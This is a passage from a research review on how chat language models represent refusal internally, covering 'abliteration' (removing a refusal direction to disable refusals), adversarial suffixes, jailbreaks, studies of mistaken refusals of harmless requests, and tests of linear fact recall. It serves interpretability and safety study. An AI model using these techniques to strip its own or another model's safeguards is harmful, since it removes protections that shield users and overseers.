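If the direction affected only refusals, removing it should leave other behaviour unchanged. Arditi and colleagues tested this on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. The table gives scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

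| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

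Most changes on the first three tests were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Yi 34B, which fell on MMLU, and Qwen 7B, which fell further, by 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama 3 8B answered that the premise was wrong, while the edited model suggested possible reasons for the secrecy.

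In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B's TruthfulQA score rose as they added more of a refusal direction, from 45.3 to 64.6 in one setting. The model had become more cautious and more likely to decline to answer, which the test rewards. So a lower score after removing the direction doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge.

Other side effects appear in tasks where the model has nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two newer models with publicly available edited copies. "Abliteration" is a popular name for this kind of edit. Each week, the models predicted whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall. The unedited models never refused. The edited copies predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. Both edited models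 also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own predictions. Yet stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, so the edit doesn't simply make models bolder. A third party made the edited copies, and the method may differ in detail from the 2024 study's.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Removing the refusal direction raised the rate at which the model reported one from 10.8% to 63.8%. It also raised the rate of false reports, when nothing had been injected, from 0% to 7.3%. The paper hypothesises that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states.

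By contrast, removing the direction from OLMo-3 7B changed the model's score for moral judgement by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*). Removing the direction therefore leaves much of a model's knowledge and judgement in place, but it also affects behaviour that has little to do with harmful requests. Standard benchmarks can easily miss such changes because they test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

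### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they caution that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their calculation can't show which, because the harmful requests are also the ones the models refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation and calls the result a "harmfulness direction".

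To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where the model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the chat format's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions calculated at these two positions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

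Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

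In an example of a harmful request from *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adding the refusal direction produced "No" even though the right answer was "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction doesn't stand for harm, since a harm signal should have produced the right answer. It is weaker evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, because the direction may simply favour negative replies, which would hide any change in judgement. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering words that express refusal.

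An edited Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to, so the edit doesn't merely block those words. The edited model also picked out the same requests to reject from a list as the unedited model, although its reasons made little sense. Evidently, the model can identify requests it is supposed to refuse without refusing them.

Harmfulness is probably one of the signals that lead to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal activity between matched requests, starting with a single harm direction and then including more moral content. Swapping more content changed the model's moral judgements further, but added little to the effect that the harm direction alone had on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content, so this result may not apply to other models.

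Researchers also disagree about where the direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, which don't refuse, and found that on harmful requests the base models' activations already pointed along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. This suggests that chat training uses an existing signal, perhaps one for harm. But in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the directions calculated in the base and chat models, about twice the level expected by chance, and concludes that chat training builds most of the direction. The two studies used different models and measured slightly different things. A base model's activations can respond to harm along the chat model's direction even if most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along other directions.

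### A direction rather than a place

These experiments localise refusal to a direction, but not to a layer or a few weights. Even when Arditi and colleagues added the direction at only one layer, the residual stream carried it to every later layer, so the result doesn't show which layers normally cause the model to refuse.

A few attention heads may still contribute more than others, as they did in Qwen 1.8B. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a decisive head in Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts the model had refused, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a prompt the model had answered. None of the 15 heads they report changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Ten cases are too few to rule out a decisive head, but the result fits the idea that many components contribute to the direction. If so, an edit that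 removes their combined output can work even though changing any one of them does little.

### Mistaken refusals of harmless requests

Chat models also refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" If these refusals use exactly the same direction as correct ones, editing that direction can't stop the mistakes without affecting correct refusals.

Wang and colleagues calculated a false-refusal direction by comparing activations on two sets of harmless requests, those that models refuse and ordinary ones. Removing this direction from Llama 2 7B stopped the mistaken refusals but also made the model answer many harmful requests. They then subtracted the part of the false-refusal direction that lay along the direction for correct refusals, and removed only the remainder from the model. The share of requests the model answered rose from 14.8% to 65.6%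 on a difficult set of harmless requests, but only from 2.3% to 3.1% on harmful ones.

The gains varied across the five models tested. Llama 2 70B went from answering 4.7% of the same harmless requests to answering 30.5%, and Gemma 7B went from 60.9% to 74.2%. Scores on MMLU and ARC changed by about a point or less.

The adjusted direction is perpendicular to the direction for correct refusals by construction. The main finding is that removing it still reduces mistaken refusals while leaving most correct ones in place. Removing the direction for correct refusals stopped both kinds, so mistaken refusals seem to depend on something they share with correct refusals and also on something of their own. With the adjusted direction removed, Llama 2 7B would explain how to "kill the lights" but still wouldn't explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the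 fish question shares a feature of violence with harmful requests.

Maskey and colleagues doubt that mistaken refusals have a single direction of their own. They studied harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and it varied from task to task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction lowered the rate of mistaken refusals by only two thirds as many percentage points as it lowered the rate of correct ones. Edits tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals in their tests, but also many correct ones.

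The 48 mistaken refusals in their main dataset came from only two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, so the evidence for variation between tasks is limited. They do report a similar pattern in a larger set, and Wang and colleagues' results don't contradict such variation. Wang and colleagues' single direction also reduced refusals of harmless requests from other datasets, but Llama 2 7B still refused more than half of the hardest questions in one of them.

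## How many directions refusal uses

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests. Other directions might work just as well, and a model may use different directions to decline incomplete requests and dangerous ones.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues collected 11 categories of requests that a model should decline. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. In the other four, the request is incomplete, has no definite answer, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. For each category, they used Arditi and colleagues' method to calculate a direction from 32 requests that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. They did this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, but compared the directions with each other only in Gemma.

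The cosine similarity between two categories' refusal directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and was close to zero for some pairs. Directions calculated for the same category from different requests usually had a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

A cosine similarity near 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions share the same baseline of harmless requests. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless requests form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common.

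### The same effect in different words

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The unedited model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen responded similarly to most directions, but the one for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

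The directions' effects can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything. At less than a third of that strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of the harmful requests. But with the four non-safety directions, it refused only 38% to 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 56% to 82% with the safety directions. The non-safety directions may simply have a weaker effect. The 38% to 40% figures are also hard to interpret, because the unedited model refused 50% of the harmless requests, and it isn't clear why adding a refusal direction would reduce refusals.

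The wording of the refusals differed more clearly. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for incomplete requests made the model reply that it couldn't understand the question. With the direction for unsupported requests, it replied that it was only a text-based AI without a body. In Gemma, that direction made the model cite its own limits in all 25 sampled refusals. The effect was less consistent in Llama, which most often gave safety as its reason for refusing with nine of the 11 directions.

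Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the change in wording in Gemma 2 9B. They added the direction for harmful requests to ten prompts that the model already refused, such as requests for its system prompt. The rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while with random directions of the same size it was about 1 to 2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording.

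### A shared core and a specific tail

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the 11 directions have in common. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

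x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each direction d_j is called a feature, and its weight z_j is how active the feature is. Training minimises the reconstruction error. The standard version also penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them are zero for any one input. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a grammatical structure or a topic.

Joad and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features for each of three layers in Gemma. For each of 11 refusal categories, they listed the 1,000 features that fired most often on refused requests relative to answered ones. They report that a core of roughly 880 to 890 features per layer appears on all 11 lists, while a longer tail appears on only a few. Features in the tail respond to things like requests for drawings or exact predictions of the future.

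The core can't be as large as reported. The paper also counts the features shared by each pair of lists, and in every layer some pairs share fewer than 800, so all 11 lists must have fewer than 800 in common. Long lists may also exaggerate the overlap. Khindkar and Povarova used a dictionary of this kind in which only about 91 features are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that rarely fire, and these could be on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal.

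Adding the features to the model gives better evidence that they matter. Joad and colleagues averaged just ten features per category into one direction and added it to Gemma. Refusals rose for both harmful and harmless requests in all 11 cases, while random features had a much weaker effect.

Khindkar and Povarova instead removed features, 250 at a time. Removing those most associated with harmful requests lowered Gemma's refusal rate on such requests from 100% to 55%, but it still refused 100% of questions about itself. Removing those most associated with questions about the model lowered its refusal rate on those questions to 35%, but on harmful requests only to 95%. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal depend partly on different features. However, each category had at most 20 prompts, and after the second removal the model mostly evaded questions about itself instead of answering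 them.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that much of a refusal direction concerns wording. In a small model, the direction split into features for hedging, apology, official language and polite phrasing. Only the feature that produces the usual opening word of a refusal accounted for the causal effect.

A dictionary is only one way to divide up a model's activations. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, cite a finding that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that some features have no effect on the output even though they match a known concept almost perfectly. These made up 9% of matched features in an excellent autoencoder and up to 77% in a poor one.

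### Removing one category's direction

Joad and colleagues also removed one direction at a time and counted how many refusals stopped. They conclude that a direction from a single category transfers poorly to the others, while a direction averaged over all 11 categories stops most refusals.

But the paper's text and summary table give different results for removing the safety direction. According to the text, removing it nearly eliminates refusals in most safety categories. In the table, removing the main safety category's direction stops only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. The text probably describes another safety direction, included in the appendix, that was calculated from a separately curated sample of the same dataset. The table below shows the percentage of refusals that stopped in both sets of results.

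| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety category | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Range across the 11 categories | 0.0–14.1 | 14.1–39.8 | 0.9–91.8 |
| Curated safety sample | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |
| Even mix of categories, average of five samples | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Filtered mix of categories, average of five samples | 78.9 | 65.5 | 51.4 |
| Mixed direction, as reported in the summary table | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

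The summary figures for the mixed direction don't match the results for the even mix either. For Gemma and Llama, they equal the appendix's results for the best single sample of the filtered mix. For Qwen, the figure equals the result for the curated safety sample, which contains only the safety category.

The curated safety direction did nearly as well as the filtered mix in Gemma and Llama and much better in Qwen, so these results don't show that a direction has to average over many categories to work broadly. The problem with the single-category directions is also worse than poor transfer. In Gemma, the main safety direction stopped only 2.5% of refusals in the safety categories, the kind of refusal it came from.

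A direction's effect seems to depend heavily on which requests are averaged to compute it. In Qwen, directions computed from five samples of the same even mix stopped between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals. When a direction fails to stop refusals, the cause may therefore be a poor estimate rather than a separate mechanism.

The curated direction gives better evidence that refusal has more than one component. In Gemma, it stopped 95.7% of refusals in the safety categories but 25.0% in the other four. The gap was much smaller in Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% and 53.3%), so the overlap between the two groups seems to vary by model.

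### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for a vector that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. They also required that removing it barely change the model's answers to harmless requests.

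The optimised vectors controlled refusal about as well as the averaged direction, with fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. So part of the damage from removing the averaged direction probably comes from components that aren't needed for refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of working directions. A refusal cone consists of every direction of the form

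r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

where the b vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The weights can't be negative because a negative one could turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in smaller models.

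Five perpendicular directions can't all be rough estimates of one true direction. Their squared cosines with that direction sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.2. If harmful requests pushed the stream along that direction only, removing a vector with a squared cosine of 0.2 would leave 80% of the push.

But optimised directions may control refusal through pathways the model does not normally use, though this is less likely in the residual stream than in an MLP layer. A cone therefore shows that many directions can control refusal, but it is weaker evidence of how many the model uses.

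### Perpendicular but not independent

Two perpendicular directions don't necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. Removing one doesn't change the residual stream's component along the other at that layer, but later layers compute new contributions from what is left, and those can change along both directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, but removing either weakened the model's later activity along the other. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction at any layer.

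They found several directions that came close to this standard and still stopped refusals more often than random ones, though each new direction tended to work less well than the last. Removing them together stopped more refusals than removing one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more stopped more refusals than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions taken from different layers gave no such improvement.

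This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. The additive effect also suggests that the model may add up several signals and refuse when the total is high enough. If each direction could cause a refusal on its own, removing one would rarely prevent a refusal.

To check whether ordinary inputs can affect one of these directions, the researchers optimised adversarial suffixes to reduce the model's activity along it. The suffixes reduced that activity, and 36% of them stopped the model from refusing, about the same rate as removing the direction. But the researchers also optimised the suffixes to make the model comply, which could have worked through other directions. They also acknowledge that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

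### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Some of the directions may be stages of one process. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the request, and refusal, at the end of the prompt. If the model computes the refusal signal from the harmfulness signal, removing either could stop the refusal, and a researcher would find two effective directions within the same process.

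The harmfulness directions in their study varied more across types of risk than the refusal directions did. This suggests that several ways of recognising harm lead to a common refusal signal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, seemed to suppress the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests.

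*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar separation in models trained to reason step by step. In a classification task, pushing against a "compliance" direction made the models reply "I cannot assist", while pushing against a direction for perceived harmfulness made them do the task and call the content safe. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two as separable directions and describes a fine-tuning method that ties them together.

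A chain can't easily explain the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. If the model computed the refusal signal from the harmfulness signal, removing the harmfulness signal should weaken the refusal signal, and their standard for independence excludes pairs that affect each other this way. Both ideas could be right if several signals feed into refusal and some of them pass through more than one stage.

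### Dormant backup features

Refusal may also use some features only when others are suppressed. Prakash and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B need in order to refuse. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they identified were inactive on the prompts tested. Yet when they suppressed only the active features, many refusals returned. They infer that suppressing some features activates others that compensate, which they call "hydra" features.

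These features don't behave like a backup detector of harm, and may partly be a side effect of the suppression. In Llama, about three quarters became active at tokens belonging to the chat format, nearly all of them at the special token that opens every input. That token can attend only to itself, so its activations can't reflect whether the request that follows is harmful. The features may still push the model towards refusing in general. Raising them in Gemma led the model to describe meditation as potentially harmful.

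Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation for apparent backups. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true, and weakened, by varying amounts, the neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. These components already opposed the signal in the unedited model, so weakening it reduced their opposition and made them look like backups. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test refusal, but autoencoder features often stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, so a gradual change could look like a feature suddenly switching on.

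Weight orthogonalisation also limits backups, because it stops them from writing along the refusal direction. A backup could restore refusals only by writing along a different direction.

### One direction or many

Supporters of both views agree that changing one well-chosen direction can stop or cause most safety refusals in many open models. Joad and colleagues argue against a single direction, but they also describe refusal as having a single control knob. The two sides disagree about how the model represents refusal internally. "Mediated by a single direction" is accurate if it means that one direction carries enough of the signal that removing it stops most refusals of harmful requests, but too strong if it means that no other direction carries any of the signal or that every kind of refusal depends on the same direction.

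It is still uncertain how many directions a model normally uses to refuse. The averaged direction comes from the model's own activations but can mix several signals, while optimisation can find extra directions that the model doesn't normally use. A five-dimensional cone therefore isn't evidence of five natural refusal signals. Independent directions have additive effects, and an edit can stop nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals while leaving most of its other refusals in place. These two findings are more convincing evidence that models use several directions.

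The number of directions may also depend on training. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions taken from late in a model's initial training could steer the finished chat model slightly, and directions from later training stages steered it much more effectively. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), developers can train models to keep refusing after someone removes one direction, so training at least partly determines whether refusal relies on a single direction.

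## Tests of linearity that do not rely on edits

A successful ROME edit is weak evidence that a model recalls facts linearly, because ROME's search for a value can succeed even if the later layers are highly nonlinear. The key also comes out of a nonlinear step. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the MLP layers in Llama models, which turn an input h into the key that the down-projection receives:

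key = SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where the entries of W_gate h are large and positive, doubling h roughly quadruples the corresponding entries of the key, whereas a linear function would only double them. To find out whether the path from subject to answer is linear, researchers have to test it directly.

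### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer. Let F(s) be the vector in the last layer from which the model produces "trumpet". Near any one subject s₀, a smooth function is approximately linear:

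F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how much each entry of the output changes with each entry of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this approximation over eight subjects to get one map for the whole relation:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian, b is a constant vector, and β is a single number for each model (2.25 for GPT-J). W can be computed for any F that has a derivative. As *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out, evidence of linearity comes from the map working on cases that weren't used to build it.

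The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and used only facts the model recalled correctly. The researchers counted how often the map's top token matched the model's. The fit was good for 48% of the relations, and the average agreement in GPT-J was 59%. The table gives results for four relations, with ranges for different wordings of the prompt. Its last column covers an editing test described below.

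| Relation | Map agrees with GPT-J | Edits through the map succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Sport a person plays | 78–81% | 90% |
| A person's occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The linear map failed for company CEOs. No linear method tested matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations the map handled worst were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies.

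For the editing test, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", they took the last-layer vectors for the two answers, o and o′, and calculated a change to the subject's vector:

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

Here W⁺ is a pseudoinverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 59% agreement for the map itself. Part of the gap comes from choosing the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make edits succeed. An edit also only needs to move s in roughly the right direction, because the model's own nonlinear layers then compute the answer. An edit derived from a linear map can therefore succeed even where the map describes the model badly.

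The good fits aren't strictly linear either. When Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects, the model's output changed about 4.2 times as much as W predicted for capital cities, and 2.5 times as much for sports. For a linear function the ratio would be 1. They attribute the difference to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, and they introduced β to compensate. Without β, average agreement in GPT-J falls to 43%. The map for capitals is good at picking the right word, but it underestimates how much the output changes between subjects.

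The information may be stored linearly even when the fit is poor, because eight derivatives may be too few to find the linear map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on many more examples per relation and found much more linear structure than an earlier study based on derivatives. A map scores 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. On subjects left out of training, the average score at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people.

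However, a trained map can pick up information that the model reads in some other way or doesn't use at all. Hernandez and colleagues give an example of unused information. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the linear map applied to the subject still ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

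### What the maps measure in newer models

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* and found the same wide spread. The map's output matched the model's for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

To explain the spread, they took derivatives from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with a subject's name in the gap. They then checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as the country's capital. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own linear map worked. In six other models, up to the size of Qwen3.8 27B, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Relations seem to look linear when the subject's name alone, without the question, already makes the answer likely.

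Training data may be one reason. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear maps work better for relations whose subjects and answers often appear together in the training text. In OLMo-3, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation for this co-occurrence measure (0.46) than for their own.

Some high scores are weaker evidence of linearity than they appear. A linear map can do well on the gender of a name because there are only two answers. The test counts only the first token of an answer, and for people's universities, OLMo-3's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. Capitals may also be easier to predict when they are the country's best-known city. For 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, the model named every capital correctly but the linear map named only 12, though the settings differed somewhat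 from the main test.

For the same 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from the capital map with the matrix part, βWs, from the map for largest cities. This combination still produced 12 capitals, while the constant alone produced none. So the matrix part seems to supply general information about the country, and the constant determines the kind of answer. If that holds for other relations, "one matrix per relation" overstates how specialised the matrices are.

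### Features that need more than one direction

Concepts that don't fit on a line pose a different challenge to linearity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be split into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Using sparse autoencoders, they found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B.

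If Monday has position 0 and Sunday position 6, day d lies at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone can't be used to tell them apart. No single steering vector moves every day forward by one. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday, but it moves Thursday from (−0.90, 0.43) to (−1.28, 1.21), which is still closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day.

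Rotating the circle of weekdays by a seventh of a turn moves each day forward by one, and a rotation is a linear map. Circular features therefore count against the idea that every concept is one direction, but not against linear maps. Engels and colleagues similarly call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a plane, and nonlinear only in that the plane has more than one dimension.

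To check whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the day's representation to another point on the circle and replaced everything else at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole state from a prompt about the other day.

However, the models may not use the circle of months to do the addition. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The addition relies on other circular features, with periods such as 5 and 10, and the circle of months reappears only in later layers. Both studies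 can be right, because Engels and colleagues intervened on the representation of the starting day or month, not on the addition.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because the representation of "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states instead. When they moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

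Times of day shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as times of day did. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle of days changed it by one to two hours.

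### A bottleneck is not a linear function

A step-like response is also possible when only one direction matters. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on its activation x only through p = rᵀx, where r is a direction of length one:

f(x) = g(p)

This is a one-dimensional bottleneck, and g can be any function. Deleting r from x makes p zero, so f equals g(0) for every input. If g(0) corresponds to answering the request, the edit stops every refusal. For f to be linear as well, g has to be a straight line.

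The table compares three versions of g. The first is linear, with g(p) = p. In the second, the model refuses whenever p exceeds 1, and in the third, it refuses only when p is between 1 and 3. For the last two, 1 means that the model refuses and 0 means that it doesn't.

| Input and change | p | Linear | Threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no change | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful request, r deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
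| Harmless request, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request, 0.5r added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request, 2r added | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request, 4r added | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, deleting r removes refusal and adding 2r produces it. The threshold function is not linear, because an activation with p = 0.6 does not produce refusal, but the sum of two such activations, with p = 1.2, does. To tell the three functions apart, a researcher has to add r at several strengths.

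The bottleneck also does not limit how the model computes p. Earlier layers could multiply a signal for harm by a signal for whether the user is serious, and deleting r would still have the same effect. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' view that linear edits hide differences between kinds of refusal.

Deletion alone doesn't establish a bottleneck. If the model refuses only when p and a second signal q both exceed 1, deleting r stops every refusal, even though q matters just as much. Then adding r to a harmless request with a low q would have no effect. Arditi and colleagues produced refusals by adding their direction to harmless requests, which is evidence against this simple two-signal explanation.

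A linear function can also need more than one direction. Rotating the weekday circle, for example, needs two. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits through their relation maps worked better as the edits kept more of each map's directions, up to about 256.

### Is refusal nonlinear?

Much of the evidence against a single refusal direction is not evidence of nonlinearity. For example, the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that several directions can control refusal, but a linear function can have several inputs.

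Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue directly for nonlinearity in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*. They recorded activations on harmful and harmless requests in six small models and reduced them to a few dimensions using different methods. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP, a nonlinear method, is designed to keep neighbouring points together. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap between the two groups and −1 means very strong separation, PCA's best scores were between −0.40 and −0.51, and UMAP's between −0.65 and −0.89.

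Comparing PCA with UMAP is a poor test of linearity. PCA doesn't use information about which requests are harmful, so it can discard a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests but accounts for little of the variation. UMAP tends to produce compact clusters even when a flat boundary would separate the groups. A fairer test would compare a linear classifier with a nonlinear one. Hildebrandt and colleagues also didn't change any activations, so their results can't show what causes the models to refuse.

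*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) offers causal evidence that a nonlinear feature controls refusal, since a linear version of the same learned intervention had little effect. But a learned intervention may produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as ROME's optimised values can.

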